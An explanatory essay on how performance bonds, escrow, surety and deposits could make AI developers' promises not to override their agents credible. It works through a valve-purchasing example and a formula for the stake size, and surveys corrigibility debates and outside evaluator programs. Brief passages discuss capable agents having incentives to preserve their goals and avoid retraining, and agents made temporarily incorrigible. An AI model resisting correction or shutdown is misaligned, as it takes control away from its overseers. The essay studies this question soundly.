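# Performance Bonds and Contractual Penalties Behind Promises Not to Override an AI Agent

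## Why an AI agent's promise depends on its developer, and how money could back it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or company with little supervision. It compares offers, negotiates, places orders and pays. Some of this work involves making promises to outsiders, and the agent's developer can nearly always stop it from keeping them. Performance bonds and contractual penalties put the developer's own money at risk, which gives outsiders a reason to rely on the agent. Builders and government contractors have long used both, but using them to back an AI agent's promises is new.

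Suppose a developer's purchasing agent promises a supplier to buy 1,000 valves a month at $50 each for a year, and the supplier buys tooling in reliance on that promise. After four months the market price drops to $40. The developer would save $80,000 by getting out of the remaining eight months of orders, and it can do so without announcing that it is breaking a promise. It can switch the agent off, or retrain it to treat an agreed price as an opening offer. It can instruct the agent not to order above the market price, or feed it false stock figures so that it calculates that the warehouse needs no valves. Each of these is an override, meaning any act by which a developer stops, retrains, re-instructs or misinforms its agent so that the agent does not do what it promised.

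The supplier here is the counterparty, meaning it relies on the agent's commitment. It needs both the agent's promise to buy and a non-override promise, which is the developer's promise to let the agent carry out that commitment.

An agent can also fail to keep a promise when nobody interferes. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that agents make without the means to keep them. It considers an agent's tools and whether the agent can act after its turn in the conversation ends, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions and create obligations for third parties. The study covers promises to an agent's own user, and the supplier is an outsider, but these criteria mostly apply to the supplier too. A purchasing agent that forgets the supplier between sessions cannot hold a price for a year, however much money its developer has staked on not overriding it. The valve case therefore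 assumes that the agent has the means to keep its promise, and that the developer may or may not let it use them.

### Why the developer keeps the power to override

AI safety researchers mostly want developers to be able to override their agents, although the obvious remedy here would be an agent that its developer cannot override. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes corrigibility, an agent's amenability to correction, modification or shutdown by authorized humans, as a foundational safety property. Nobody knows how to guarantee it, since a sufficiently capable agent may have incentives to preserve its current goals. A corrigible agent defers only to its legitimate principals, who may include the developer, the organization that deploys it, the operator and the end user, and whose interests may conflict. In the valve case, one company fills all the roles on the buying side, and the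 supplier is not a principal.

Some technical work addresses the kind of interruption a supplier would fear. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, observes that an agent with a half-learned goal often does better by that goal if it avoids further training. Hudson's method has the agent predict how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without giving anything up, and then choose on that prediction alone, without planning further ahead. Since the prediction already assumes that no update happens, the agent gains nothing by actually preventing one. In theory, the resulting goals also give the agent an incentive to accept an override in the middle of an action. Hudson obtained corrigible behavior in gridworlds (small simulated environments) and from language models given the method in their prompts. A purchasing agent built this way would let its developer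 halt it halfway through an order.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI alignment, argued that if corrigibility leaves humans in ultimate control of the resources, they can override any binding commitment an AI makes, so no AI can trust another AI more than it trusts that AI's user or operator. This would weaken the hope that advanced AI systems will strike better bargains than people do because they can be more transparent to one another. Even if the supplier had its own agent, which could inspect the purchasing agent completely and confirm that it will honor the price, the inspection would cover the purchasing agent only as it was that day. It would not show what the developer will do to the agent in month five.

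Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has written a good deal about corrigibility, replied that delegating effectively to an AI and using AI to make binding commitments are separate problems. If people can bind themselves by any mechanism, they can then delegate to a corrigible AI, and the AI never has to be beyond correction. In the valve case, the developer would first bind itself to the supplier and then let its agent, still fully correctable, do the buying.

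Christiano's answer seems right, but it is less of a refutation than it may look. Dai claims that the supplier cannot trust the agent more than it trusts the developer. Christiano leaves that limit in place and proposes making the developer more trustworthy. This depends on finding a mechanism for doing so, which his reply assumes exists. Part of the original hope is also lost, because the supplier again has to rely on contracts, deposits and courts, which work no faster for software than for people.

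Christiano also considered an AI that enforces an agreement between two parties. Christiano found such a system somewhat scary, and a big reason was that neither party could have the power to correct it. Perhaps a judiciary could hold that power instead, but someone would have to construct the judiciary, which would raise the same questions.

The disagreement resurfaced in a discussion of a short story called "April 15, 2040", in which an AI assistant explains to its user that it can sign an agreement only by committing never to break it, even on the user's orders. Dai pointed out that an assistant in this position has to remove its own corrigibility to cooperate. The reply expressed the same unease about making such an exception and suggested two ways to avoid it. One is to put the resources in escrow, using a simple mechanism that nobody can correct and that releases them under certain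 conditions. The other is to let the AI be incorrigible only for the very short time a single action takes, such as making a purchase.

A follow-up question was whether momentary incorrigibility and escrow are enough to keep an AI competitive. In the valve example, momentary incorrigibility would secure this month's order but not those for the rest of the year. Escrow could cover the whole year if the developer deposited $600,000 at the start and the mechanism paid out $50,000 on each delivery. The developer could then retrain its agent without affecting the payments, because it could no longer reach the money. This commitment is strong but costly, because it ties up the full contract price when a smaller sum might be enough to deter the developer from walking away. A simple mechanism also cannot detect defective valves.

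Other participants suggested alternatives. One was to keep the AI corrigible but require every human party to the agreement to consent to an override, which would let the valve supplier veto repairs to somebody else's agent. Another was to make an AI corrigible except where an order would break the law. The commenter who suggested this noted that a user might make the AI believe it was in a different country. This would be an override by misinformation, and it would work against most attempts to write the exception into the agent, since whoever controls what an agent sees has a good deal of control over what it does.

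### Making retreat expensive

If the developer is the one that has to be bound, the relevant theory goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay's main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Declaring $16,000 to be the limit achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $16,000 the buyer comes out $4,000 ahead. At $16,001 the house and the forfeit together cost $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, so a seller who can see it has to accept that price or lose the sale.

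The buyer in this story uses the forfeit to squeeze the seller, whereas the developer wants to use it to reassure the supplier. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, from credible commitments, which safeguard a relationship and support exchange. Both appear mainly where someone has made an irreversible, specialized investment, as the supplier has here in its tooling. Besides deterring the developer from walking away, the forfeit can compensate the supplier if the developer does so anyway. The developer's willingness to put up the money is also some evidence about its plans, because the offer would be expensive for a developer that expected to walk away.

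Schelling treats promising as a separate problem that arises whenever an agreement leaves either side an incentive to cheat. Corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which gives them the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to or contract with a company they could not sue. An AI purchasing agent owns nothing and the supplier cannot take it to court, so it depends on its developer for that power. Even the right to be sued may not be enough. Schelling gives the example of a contractor who loses a suit but has no assets to pay damages. A young AI company with large debts could be in much the same position, which gives a supplier a reason to want money set aside before anything goes wrong.

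Schelling saw a weakness in commitments by contract. The seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. This is possible because the forfeit would only move money between people, and those people can agree to cancel the payment. The supplier should worry about this if the developer's forfeit would go to a friendly outsider, but not if it would go to the supplier, who would then have to agree to any release.

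Another of Schelling's devices is to negotiate through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and to let the other side see this. The agent could be a messenger who can't be reached until the deadline has passed. An AI purchasing agent whose trained parameters nobody could alter would also work, but corrigibility rules out such an agent.

The sender of the out-of-reach messenger has lost the power to retreat, while the buyer with the house bet can still pay $17,000 for the house but would lose the bet. Schelling's (1984) *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* includes both types in its list of self-control methods for people who expect to be tempted. Someone who may want to drive later can throw the car keys into the darkness. A smoker can arrange to owe $100 to a detested political candidate for any cigarette smoked without twenty-four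 hours' notice, but is still able to light up.

As with the smoker, a stake makes breaking the commitment expensive but still possible. A developer that has staked $30,000 on the valve contract and would save $80,000 by leaving will probably leave, so the size of the stake has to reflect what the developer could gain. Leaving for this reason would be an opportunistic override, which a developer makes because it profits from breaking the commitment. The developer can also still make a safety override, which prevents harm from the agent or from carrying out its commitment. If the purchasing agent starts emptying the company's accounts, the developer can shut it down immediately and dispute the forfeit later, though a large enough forfeit might make the developer hesitate. The developer's contract could include exceptions, as the smoker's rule does for advance notice.

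### The instruments

The stake is the money the developer loses if someone can establish that it overrode the agent. Several existing instruments could create this stake. They differ mostly in who pays first and who bears the final loss.

A posted bond is money that the developer deposits in advance and forfeits if it overrides the agent. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by the US government, allows something similar. FAR's *28.204 Alternatives in lieu of corporate or individual sureties* lets a contractor deposit its own security instead of finding a guarantor, and the agency must return it once the obligation has ended. Under FAR's *28.204-2 Certified or cashier's checks, bank drafts, money orders, or currency*, the deposit can be cash or a certified check for the full sum of the bond. With a posted bond, the developer both pays first and bears the loss,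 so the supplier does not have to worry about whether the developer will still be solvent in December.

Escrow can hold a posted bond as well as a purchase price. Section 17003 of the California Financial Code defines it as an arrangement in which one person delivers money or something else of value to a third person, who holds it until a specified event and then passes it on. The developer deposits the money first, either as the price of its valves or as a bond that it loses if it overrides the agent. The California definition covers sales, transfers and leases of property, so it fits monthly valve payments better than a deposit the developer would forfeit by retraining the agent.

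Liquidated damages are a sum, fixed in the contract, that a party owes if it breaches. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Liquidated Damages Provisions*, an archived manual for government lawyers, such clauses are enforceable when they are fair and reasonable attempts to fix compensation for the anticipated loss; a sum out of proportion to that loss makes the clause a penalty, which a court may refuse to enforce. Nobody sets money aside beforehand, so the developer bears the loss only if it pays after the breach. If it refuses, the supplier has to sue, and if it has no assets, the supplier bears the loss.

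A surety bond adds a guarantor. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* names the parties as the principal, who owes the obligation, the obligee, whom the bond protects, and the surety, usually an insurance company, which answers for the principal. In the valve case, these would be the developer, the supplier and the insurer. The surety pays the supplier first, and section 2847 of the California Civil Code then requires the developer to reimburse the surety for what it paid, including necessary costs. The developer therefore bears the loss unless it is bankrupt, in which case the surety does.

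Two features of surety bonds fit an AI agent's promise less well. First, under FAR's *28.001 Definitions*, a bond assures payment of the loss the obligee sustains, to the extent stipulated, and the "penal sum" is the most the surety can owe. A supplier that lost $20,000 under a $100,000 bond of this type would collect $20,000, whereas the buyer in Schelling's house bet forfeits the whole amount regardless of anyone's loss. Second, a surety on a building contract can arrange for someone to finish the building. A surety for an AI agent could buy valves, but it has no access to the agent and cannot undo its retraining, so it can back a non-override promise only with money.

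Insurance looks similar from the supplier's side, since an insurance company again pays first, but it differs in who bears the loss afterwards. *Surety Bonds*, a guide from the insurance agency USA Insurance Network, explains that an insurer builds expected losses into its premiums, while a surety extends credit, expects no loss and has the right to recover whatever it pays out. In practice, sureties do lose money when their customers fail. Even so, the cost of an override comes back to the developer under a surety bond, whereas under an insurance policy most of it stays with the insurer, apart from any deductible and a higher premium the next year. If the developer could insure against forfeiting its own posted bond, the supplier would still get its money, but the developer would have little financial reason left to keep buying valves at $50.

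## How large the stake must be

A stake deters an override if the developer would lose more by overriding than it would gain. Let G be the developer's gain from overriding, and p the probability that the supplier proves the override and collects the money. Let L be whatever else the developer loses when that happens, such as customers who no longer trust its agents. With a stake of B, an override earns G and costs p(B + L) on average, so the developer does better to keep its promise as long as G is no more than p(B + L). Solving for B gives

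B ≥ G/p − L.

In the valve case, G was $80,000 after the price fell. If the supplier were certain to prove the override and the developer had nothing else to lose, a stake of $80,000 would cancel the profit. If the supplier could prove it only half the time, the stake would have to be $160,000, because the developer keeps the $80,000 either way and forfeits the stake only half the time. If a proven override would also cost the developer $30,000 in other business, a stake of $130,000 would be enough at those same odds.

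The condition assumes that the developer cares only about its average result. A smaller stake would deter a company that dislikes risk, while a company close to bankruptcy might ignore a much larger one. The condition also assumes that G is an amount of money. If a developer overrides its agent because a government ordered it to, or because its founder has fallen out with the supplier, the supplier may be unable to estimate G as a sum of money.

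### When nobody knows the gain in advance

The developer and the supplier sign before either knows what valves will cost in month five, so they cannot look up G. But the supplier can work out how sure it needs to be that the developer will keep the promise.

Take a bigger contract, for which the supplier has to build a production line. It gains $10 million if the developer keeps the promise and loses $30 million if the developer overrides. If q is the probability that the developer keeps the promise, the supplier expects 10q − 30(1 − q) million dollars, which is zero at q = 0.75. It should sign only if it is at least 75% confident. (This assumes that any forfeit goes to an outsider. A supplier that received the money itself would lose less from an override and could accept worse odds.)

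The supplier also needs to estimate how large G might be. Suppose G follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $20 million, so larger gains are less likely and the probability of a gain above x million dollars is e^(−x/20). That probability is 25% when x is 20 × ln 4, or about 27.7. For the developer to keep its promise 75% of the time, the stake must therefore make overriding unprofitable for every gain up to about $27.7 million. If p is 0.5, B + L must be about $55.5 million, and if L is $10 million, the stake must be about $45.5 million. Without a stake, the risk of losing L would deter only gains below $5 million, and the developer would keep its promise about 22% of the time.

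| Chance of proof and payment (p) | Average gain from overriding | Confidence the supplier wants | Stake needed | Yearly cost of the stake at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20m | 75% | $45.5m | $3.6m |
| 0.9 | $20m | 75% | $20.8m | $1.7m |
| 0.5 | $40m | 75% | $100.9m | $8.1m |
| 0.5 | $20m | 87.5% | $73.2m | $5.9m |

The last column assumes that the developer gives up an 8% annual return by leaving the money in a deposit. In the base case, the lost return is $3.6 million a year, on a contract from which the supplier hopes to make $10 million. Better evidence looks like the cheapest way to reduce this cost. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the stake by more than half and saves about $2 million a year, so the two sides could spend a fair amount on logs and inspections and still save money. Doubling the average gain more than doubles the stake, because L does not change.

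At 75% confidence the supplier only breaks even. To expect a profit of $5 million it needs 87.5% confidence, which takes a stake of $73.2 million. Each further halving of the risk adds another $27.7 million, but this constant increase comes from the exponential distribution. If the probability of a gain above x million dollars is instead 1/(1 + x/20)², the mean is still $20 million, but enormous gains are more common. The stake for 75% confidence is then only $30 million, lower than before, but for 99% confidence it is $350 million, against $174 million under the exponential. The stake needed for near-certainty therefore depends on how likely the rare, huge gains are, and the supplier will have almost no data on those.

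### Mistakes and missing evidence

Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, reaches nearly the same condition in a much more general setting, which covers any game with finitely many moves. Each player first hands over a deposit. When the game ends, the deposit-holder receives a possibly incorrect signal about what happened and repays the players based on that signal.

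In one application, several parties compute a joint result from private data, and a cheat is caught with probability ε. The deposit must be at least (u + δ − 1)/ε, where u is the payoff from cheating successfully, 1 is the payoff from honesty and δ is the margin by which cheating must be worse than honesty. This is G/p with δ added to G, since u − 1 is the gain from cheating and ε is the probability of catching it. Schwartzbach wants the margin because players may have reasons to cheat that the payoffs leave out, such as spite or revenge.

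Schwartzbach also proves that the largest deposit has to grow at least linearly with δ in any scheme that never pays out more than it takes in. The theorem gives no useful dollar figure for a particular contract, but it does mean that no payment rule in such a scheme can keep adding security while the deposit hardly grows. In the supplier's example, protection against another $10 million of temptation requires another $20 million of stake when p is 0.5. The confidence the supplier buys with the extra money depends, as above, on how common large gains are.

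Schwartzbach also shows that payments can produce any payoffs the designer wants only if the signals the deposit-holder observes reveal essentially everything that happened. There must be at least as many possible signals as outcomes, and the signal probabilities for one outcome must not be a combination of those for the others. Suppose the deposit-holder sees only that the valve orders have stopped. This happens both when the developer switches the agent off and when the agent crashes, so no payment rule based on this signal can charge the developer for one but not the other.

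The supplier only needs to make overriding worse for the developer than keeping the promise. Much weaker evidence can achieve this than would be needed to produce every conceivable set of payoffs. But with weak evidence, a developer whose agent merely crashed will sometimes pay too, which raises both the stake and the cost of posting it.

Schwartzbach's example of an online sale shows how quickly the stake rises as the judge becomes less accurate. A seller ships an item priced at $100, which is worth $50 to the seller, and a judge who is right 90% of the time settles any dispute. The buyer has to deposit $225 and the seller about $56 for cheating to leave either side at least $100 worse off. By the same formulas, the deposits would be $600 and $150 if the judge were right 60% of the time, and no deposit would be large enough if the judge did no better than a coin toss.

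*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) includes such errors in a model of repeated dealings. The model covers networks that pay independent providers to supply a service, such as data storage or wireless coverage, with their own equipment. Each provider posts a deposit. If a provider fails an audit, as honest ones sometimes do, the network's software automatically seizes some or all of the deposit (called "slashing") and moves the provider to a lower-paid probation tier.

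In this model, cheating isn't profitable if the slashed stake plus the discounted value of the lost standing is at least the gain from cheating divided by the "detection gap", which is the difference between a cheating provider's probability of failing the audit and an honest provider's. Qazi calls this a dynamic counterpart of economist Gary Becker's condition for deterring crime. It has the form B + L ≥ G/p, except that p is now the detection gap rather than a single probability. The condition must hold for the most tempting form of cheating in the worst circumstances.

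In the supplier's example, suppose the judge finds an override in 50% of the cases where there was one and in 10% of the cases where there was none. The gap between the two rates is 0.4, and the stake rises from $45.5 million to $59.3 million. An honest developer now has a 10% chance of losing that stake, an expected loss of $5.9 million, on top of $4.7 million a year for tying up the money. On a one-year contract, these together exceed the $10 million that the supplier hopes to gain. An honest developer might well refuse such terms. Qazi's model likewise requires the pay to cover expected wrongful slashing and the cost of capital, or honest providers leave.

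Halving the frequency of audits doubles the amount a provider must stand to lose. No stake deters a profitable form of cheating that is no more likely to fail the audit than honest work, at least where audits yield only a pass or a fail. Qazi sees this as the main danger for networks that sell AI computation and check it by sampling the results. As cheap imitations improve, their failure rate approaches that of honest work, and the stake needed to deter them grows without limit.

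Retraining an agent could raise the same problem. Switching an agent off is easy to detect, but a developer that retrains its agent to find slightly more faults in each delivery may produce a record that a strict but honest agent could also have produced. A given stake therefore deters a shutdown much better than a small change in the agent's behavior, and a developer that wanted to escape the contract would choose the small change.

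### Future business and deposits in instalments

If L rises, the developer has more to lose without posting more money, and in Qazi's model the network's designer can raise L through the pay scale. In one example, deterring the worst temptation requires a potential loss of 20 units, but the largest permitted stake is 10. A gap of about 10.5 units per period between normal and probation pay makes up the rest. The gap is slightly more than 10 because the provider feels this loss a period later. A platform that matches agents with suppliers could do something similar by sending less business to a developer proven to have overridden its agent.

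This works only on a developer that expects to need the platform and cannot come back under another name. Qazi has to assume that re-entry is expensive enough that a developer gains nothing by leaving to escape probation. A large AI company can't easily change its name, but a small developer might close one agent and launch another.

The prospect of future business also deters cheating less when a relationship is about to end. In the last round there is no later business to lose, so each side cheats. Each side can foresee this, so neither has a reason to behave in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this with a stake that the players build up as they go. After each round, each player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who returns the total at the end.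 A player who cheats or skips a payment loses what it has already paid in.

Spreading the payments over time keeps the cost down. Deposits are assumed to earn no interest, so money paid in early costs the most because the intermediary holds it longest. With small, constant deposits, the present value of the cost stays below a fixed limit however long the relationship lasts, while the accumulated stake keeps growing. The cheapest plan is to collect the money as late as the players' incentives allow.

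Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better still by cheating a cooperator. Each player gets 0 if both cheat and 0.6 if both cooperate, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 1. The game has two rounds, and a payoff in the second is worth 90% as much as in the first. Without deposits, both players cheat in both rounds.

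If each player deposits 0.4 after the first round, cheating in the second round gains 0.4 but forfeits the 0.4 deposit, so it brings no net gain. Cheating in the first round brings 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. Cooperating brings 0.6 minus the 0.4 deposit, then 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4), for a total of 1.1. Both players therefore cooperate throughout, and the deposit costs each of them only 0.04, the value lost by waiting a round to get the money back.

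Salizzoni and colleagues checked versions of the game from other researchers' experiments, and in most of them two or three rounds were enough for the deposits to sustain cooperation. They also prove that no payment schedule can reduce the stake below the temptation in the last round, which is 0.4 here. This minimum equals G/p − L when detection is perfect and there is no future business to lose.

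The valve contract would need the opposite schedule. If the price fell by $10 just after signing, the developer would save $120,000 over the twelve months by walking away, and that saving would shrink by $10,000 with each delivery. A stake paid in instalments would be smallest when the developer had the most to gain by leaving. Players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate early on because they want the later cooperation, but a developer paying $50 for $40 valves wants to get out of the rest of the contract. The developer would have to post its stake on the first day, and the supplier could release part of it after every delivery. Salizzoni and colleagues make a related point about international agreements, where early withdrawal is the main danger and members have to pay in sooner.

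Instalments suit a different kind of promise, where the temptation to cheat comes late, as with an agent that buys from the same supplier for years and might cheat on its final order. The paper suggests using them for AI agents that bargain repeatedly without long-term commitments, with a smart contract (a blockchain program that holds and releases money automatically) as the intermediary. Two of the paper's assumptions would be hard to meet there. Everyone has to observe what everyone else did, which is also the difficulty with retraining, and the intermediary has to be solvent and bound by its own rules. In the paper's words, the construction "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it".

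### What the developer owns and what the supplier can see

No contract can make a developer lose more than it has. If the whole company is worth W, including its future profits, then B and L together cannot exceed W, so they cannot deter an override that gains the developer more than pW. In the supplier's example, a developer worth less than $55.5 million cannot give the supplier 75% confidence. A developer worth $30 million would keep its promise about 53% of the time whether the contract set damages at $30 million or $100 million.

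A posted bond avoids the problem of a penalty the developer can't pay, but the developer still has to raise the money, which limits the bond's size. A surety bond doesn't remove this limit, because the developer can lose no more than the surety can recover from it.

Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, models how limited wealth affects a borrower. The borrower offers an interest rate, and the investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower then defaults, a court gives its endowment to the investor. A borrower with an endowment of 0.75 can credibly offer its preferred rate of 50% and earns 0.25. A borrower with an endowment of 0.1 can credibly offer only about 9% and earns 0.083. The poorer borrower would do worse by offering 50%, because the investor would lend so little that the borrower's earnings would fall to about 0.033.

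Those figures hold when the investor knows what the borrower owns. Li mainly studies the case where the investor doesn't know, and finds that every borrower then gets the same terms and earnings as the poorest possible borrower, however wealthy they are.

Suppose 80% of borrowers own 0.75 and the rest own 0.1, and all of them offer 50%. The investor fears default and lends only 0.2. The rich borrowers repay and earn 0.1 each, while the poor ones default and earn 0.3. A rich borrower could instead offer slightly less than 20%. If the investor took this as proof of wealth, it would lend almost 0.2 without fear of default, and the rich borrower would earn about 0.16.

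A poor borrower would gain nothing by making the same offer instead of the 50% one, because it would default at either rate and the loan is slightly smaller. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a rich borrower, so the original arrangement is not stable. The rich cannot settle on the lower-rate offer either, because the poor would then copy it to avoid being identified as poor. The only stable arrangement is the one that the poorest borrower could honor.

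Li extends the result to penalties that compensate nobody, using the example of government agencies that owe a statutory penalty for not paying a supplier. This case is closer to a forfeit that goes to an outsider. The proof for this case covers outcomes in which the supplier does not randomize its response.

This result depends on how suppliers interpret unexpected offers. Li uses a standard rule in game theory, the Intuitive Criterion, under which the investor assumes an offer did not come from anyone who would lose by making it, however the investor responded. Without the rule, the arrangement at 50% is also stable, and all parties prefer it to the one that survives the rule. Earlier papers on long-running relationships found that private information does affect contracts. Li suggests that the difference comes from the repetition or from how those papers choose among possible outcomes.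 Real suppliers may not reason this carefully, but a cautious supplier would probably reach a similar conclusion by assuming the worst.

Li's result gives an AI developer a reason to post the stake where the supplier can verify it. The theorem does not reduce the value of a bond in a known account, because the supplier can see it. But the harm that an override would do to the developer's reputation is mostly hidden. The supplier in the example credited the developer with an L of $10 million. If it cannot tell whether the true figure is $10 million or zero, it should assume zero, which raises the required stake from $45.5 million to $55.5 million. A secret agreement with an outsider to refund the forfeited stake would also be hidden, and would be much worse because it would offset the penalty itself.

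The $45.5 million figure averages over possible gains from overriding, which is reasonable if neither side knows the gain, G, when they sign. But a developer that already has a better offer knows G, and the supplier may not. By Li's logic, the supplier should then set the stake for the largest gain it considers possible, and an exponential distribution has no largest gain. The supplier would need some outside reason to cap G, such as a limit on how many valves the developer could buy elsewhere.

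Partial disclosure helps only if it rules out the worst case. Li applies this to credit ratings, where each borrower in a band gets the terms suited to the weakest borrower in it. Similarly, a supplier shown a certificate that a developer has posted "at least $20 million" would treat the stake as $20 million, even if the developer had posted $60 million.

### Gains that outgrow the stake

Limited wealth is mainly a problem for small developers. The largest ones have the money, but their gains from breaking a promise may outgrow any fixed sum. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By July the figure was already $100 billion. In September Anthropic alone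 had annualized revenue of about $65 billion, or $45.5 million roughly every six hours.

The growth rate of revenue matters more here than its level. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew by a factor of 3.5, from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

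Some gains from overriding don't grow with the developer's revenue. For example, the amount a developer saves by abandoning a valve contract depends on the price of valves. But if the developer's agent has promised a customer a block of computing capacity for two years, the gain from breaking that promise is whatever the capacity would earn in other uses, which could rise about as fast as the developer's revenue.

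If the average gain in the supplier's example grew by a factor of 3.5, from $20 million to $70 million, a stake of $45.5 million would provide about 33% confidence instead of 75%. A larger company also has more reputation to lose, and if L grew by the same factor, the figure would be 44%. Restoring 75% confidence would take a stake of $159 million if L had grown and $184 million if it had not.

The obvious remedy is to let the stake grow too. A fixed schedule would depend on forecasts, and Todd found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress. Tying the stake to the developer's actual revenue avoids forecasts but requires figures the supplier can check. At the pace of early 2026, each quarterly payment would have had to raise the stake by about 60%.

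The developer might also break a promise to top up the stake. The contract could treat a missed payment as a breach that forfeits the existing stake, as Salizzoni and colleagues do with skipped deposits. This works only while the existing stake is large enough to deter the developer, so each payment must be due before the gains from overriding the agent exceed the stake.

Growth may also slow. You and Bye consider the possibility that the 2026 surge was a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough to be widely useful. If so, a stake linked to revenue would soon level off. Even then, a two-year promise made at the start of 2026 would have needed protection against the surge.

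## Who decides, who holds the money and who receives it

The stake a supplier needs depends heavily on p, its chance of proving an override and collecting. That chance depends largely on the forfeiture trigger, the event defined in the contract that someone must prove before the developer loses its stake. A developer can override its agent in at least five ways, and some leave much better evidence than others.

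| Way to override | Record that someone could check | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| New weights (retraining) | A fingerprint of the model file before and after | Whether the new version treats the promise differently |
| New instructions | Dated copies of the agent's standing instructions | Whether the new wording bears on the promise |
| Withdrawn permissions | Logs at the bank, cloud provider or ordering system | Whether the developer had some other reason |
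| False inputs | The data the agent received | Whether the data were false and the developer knew it |
| Replacement by a successor | Which agent now places the orders | Whether the successor took over the promise |

Withdrawn permissions are the easiest to prove, because a bank keeps its own logs and the developer can't edit them. Changes to the agent's instructions are nearly as easy to prove if the developer has to send an outsider a fingerprint of each new version on the day it takes effect. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. Without that requirement, the developer may hold the only copy of the instructions and could rewrite it later.

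Fingerprints also work for weights, the trained parameters of the model, but the supplier has to know that the agent it deals with runs on the registered ones. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get this assurance. One is a cryptographic proof that comes with each computation. In 2023 this was possible for models the size of GPT-2, a small, early language model, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. The other is to assume honesty, watch for violations and penalize them. Most working systems do this because it is cheaper, but Sun and colleagues warn that it falls short when a few violations bring enormous gains. Gains from overriding an agent may well follow that pattern.

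None of these checks detects false inputs. If the stock figures are false, the agent stops ordering even though its weights, instructions and permissions all match the register. The best protection is probably a promise that depends on as few of the developer's figures as possible. A promise to order "1,000 valves a month" leaves less room for false figures than a promise to order "as many valves as we need".

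The parties could make the developer forfeit its stake after any change to the model's weights, which is easy to prove. But developers replace their models several times a year, and few would freeze one for a valve contract. The parties could instead require forfeiture whenever the orders stop, whatever the reason. That is also easy to prove, but the developer would then pay for crashes as well as overrides. As a compromise, the contract could presume an override if the orders stop soon after a registered change, so that the developer loses the stake unless it can show another cause.

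Neither rule catches a developer that retrains its agent to find slightly more faults in each delivery. The contract could require the developer to leave a copy of the original agent with an outsider, who would run both versions on the same inspection reports. If the original accepts 97% of deliveries and the current version 80%, the supplier has evidence that the agent has become stricter, which no log would show. Someone would still have to decide whether the change is a breach or an improvement.

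### Evaluators inside the companies

That someone would need access to the developer's systems, and two of the largest developers have recently given outsiders such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reported that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

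OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) let them see material such as source code, training data and saved versions of models, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but argued that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called it much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the evaluators' staff, decides on their requests for more access and can request redactions.

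These programs examine safety, and neither settles disputes with suppliers. But a fact-finder for a bond would need much the same access, so the terms are a useful guide to what a bond contract would have to change.

Redactions would probably matter less under a bond than they do now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, although they could freely share their highest-level conclusions. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, acknowledging that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A committee wants the evidence so that it can reach its own view, but whoever holds the bond only needs to know whether an override happened, and the supplier could agree in advance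 to accept the answer without seeing the evidence. That would place a lot of trust in a small team of evaluators, and the supplier would want a say in choosing them.

Other terms would do more damage. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a developer's own purchasing agent might well run on one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer's remark that the team had retrained the agent to get out of the valve contract would be the best available evidence of motive, but the developer could block its publication by declining to attest to it.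 A bond contract should count such a refusal against the developer.

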